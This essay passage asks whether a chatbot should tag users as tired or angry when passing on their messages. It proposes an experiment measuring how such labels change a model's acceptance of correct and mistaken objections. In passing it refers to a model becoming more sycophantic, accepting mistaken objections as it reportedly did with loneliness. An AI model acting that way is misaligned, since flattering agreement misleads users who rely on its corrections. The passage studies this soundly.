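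The other side replies that calling someone tired is an easy way to dismiss them. Suppose a nurse at the end of a night shift tells a hospital's chatbot that a dose in a patient's chart looks too high. If the system passes the message to a doctor with the note "user appears fatigued", the doctor may take the warning less seriously. The note "user appears angry" could have the same effect, but it would at least give the doctor reason to ask what the nurse was angry about. Tiredness isn't about the dose, so the fatigue label gives the doctor a reason to ignore the message without considering its content.

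The first side can fairly answer that tired people make more mistakes, so it can be reasonable to check what they say more carefully. But checking the dose is different from trusting the nurse less, and an experiment could distinguish them. Researchers could write 200 objections to a model's answers, half correct and half mistaken, and attach to each a note that the user is tired, is angry or has recently moved house, or no note at all. They would then count how many objections the model accepted.

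Suppose that without a note the model accepts 90 of the 100 correct objections and 30 of the 100 mistaken ones. If the label "tired" changed these figures to 90 and 10, it would be helping the model check more carefully. If it changed them to 70 and 10, the model would also be rejecting correct objections because of who made them. If it changed them to 95 and 60, the label would be making the model more sycophantic, as loneliness did. The note about moving house would show how much of any change comes from simply including a personal detail. Doctors and managers should take the same test, since they may discount a tired person even if the model does not.

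Researchers would need a separate study to measure how much each label reveals. They could ask people which guesses they would mind a chatbot storing or an employer reading, and test what strangers can correctly infer about someone from a month of "tired" labels compared with a month of "angry" ones. A month of "tired" might point to a new baby, a second job or an illness. If strangers learned as much from "tired" as from "angry", the first side would lose its main argument. If they learned much less, but "tired" still led people to reject correct objections, a model could use a guess about fatigue to adjust its own replies but should not pass it on to anyone deciding whether to believe the user.
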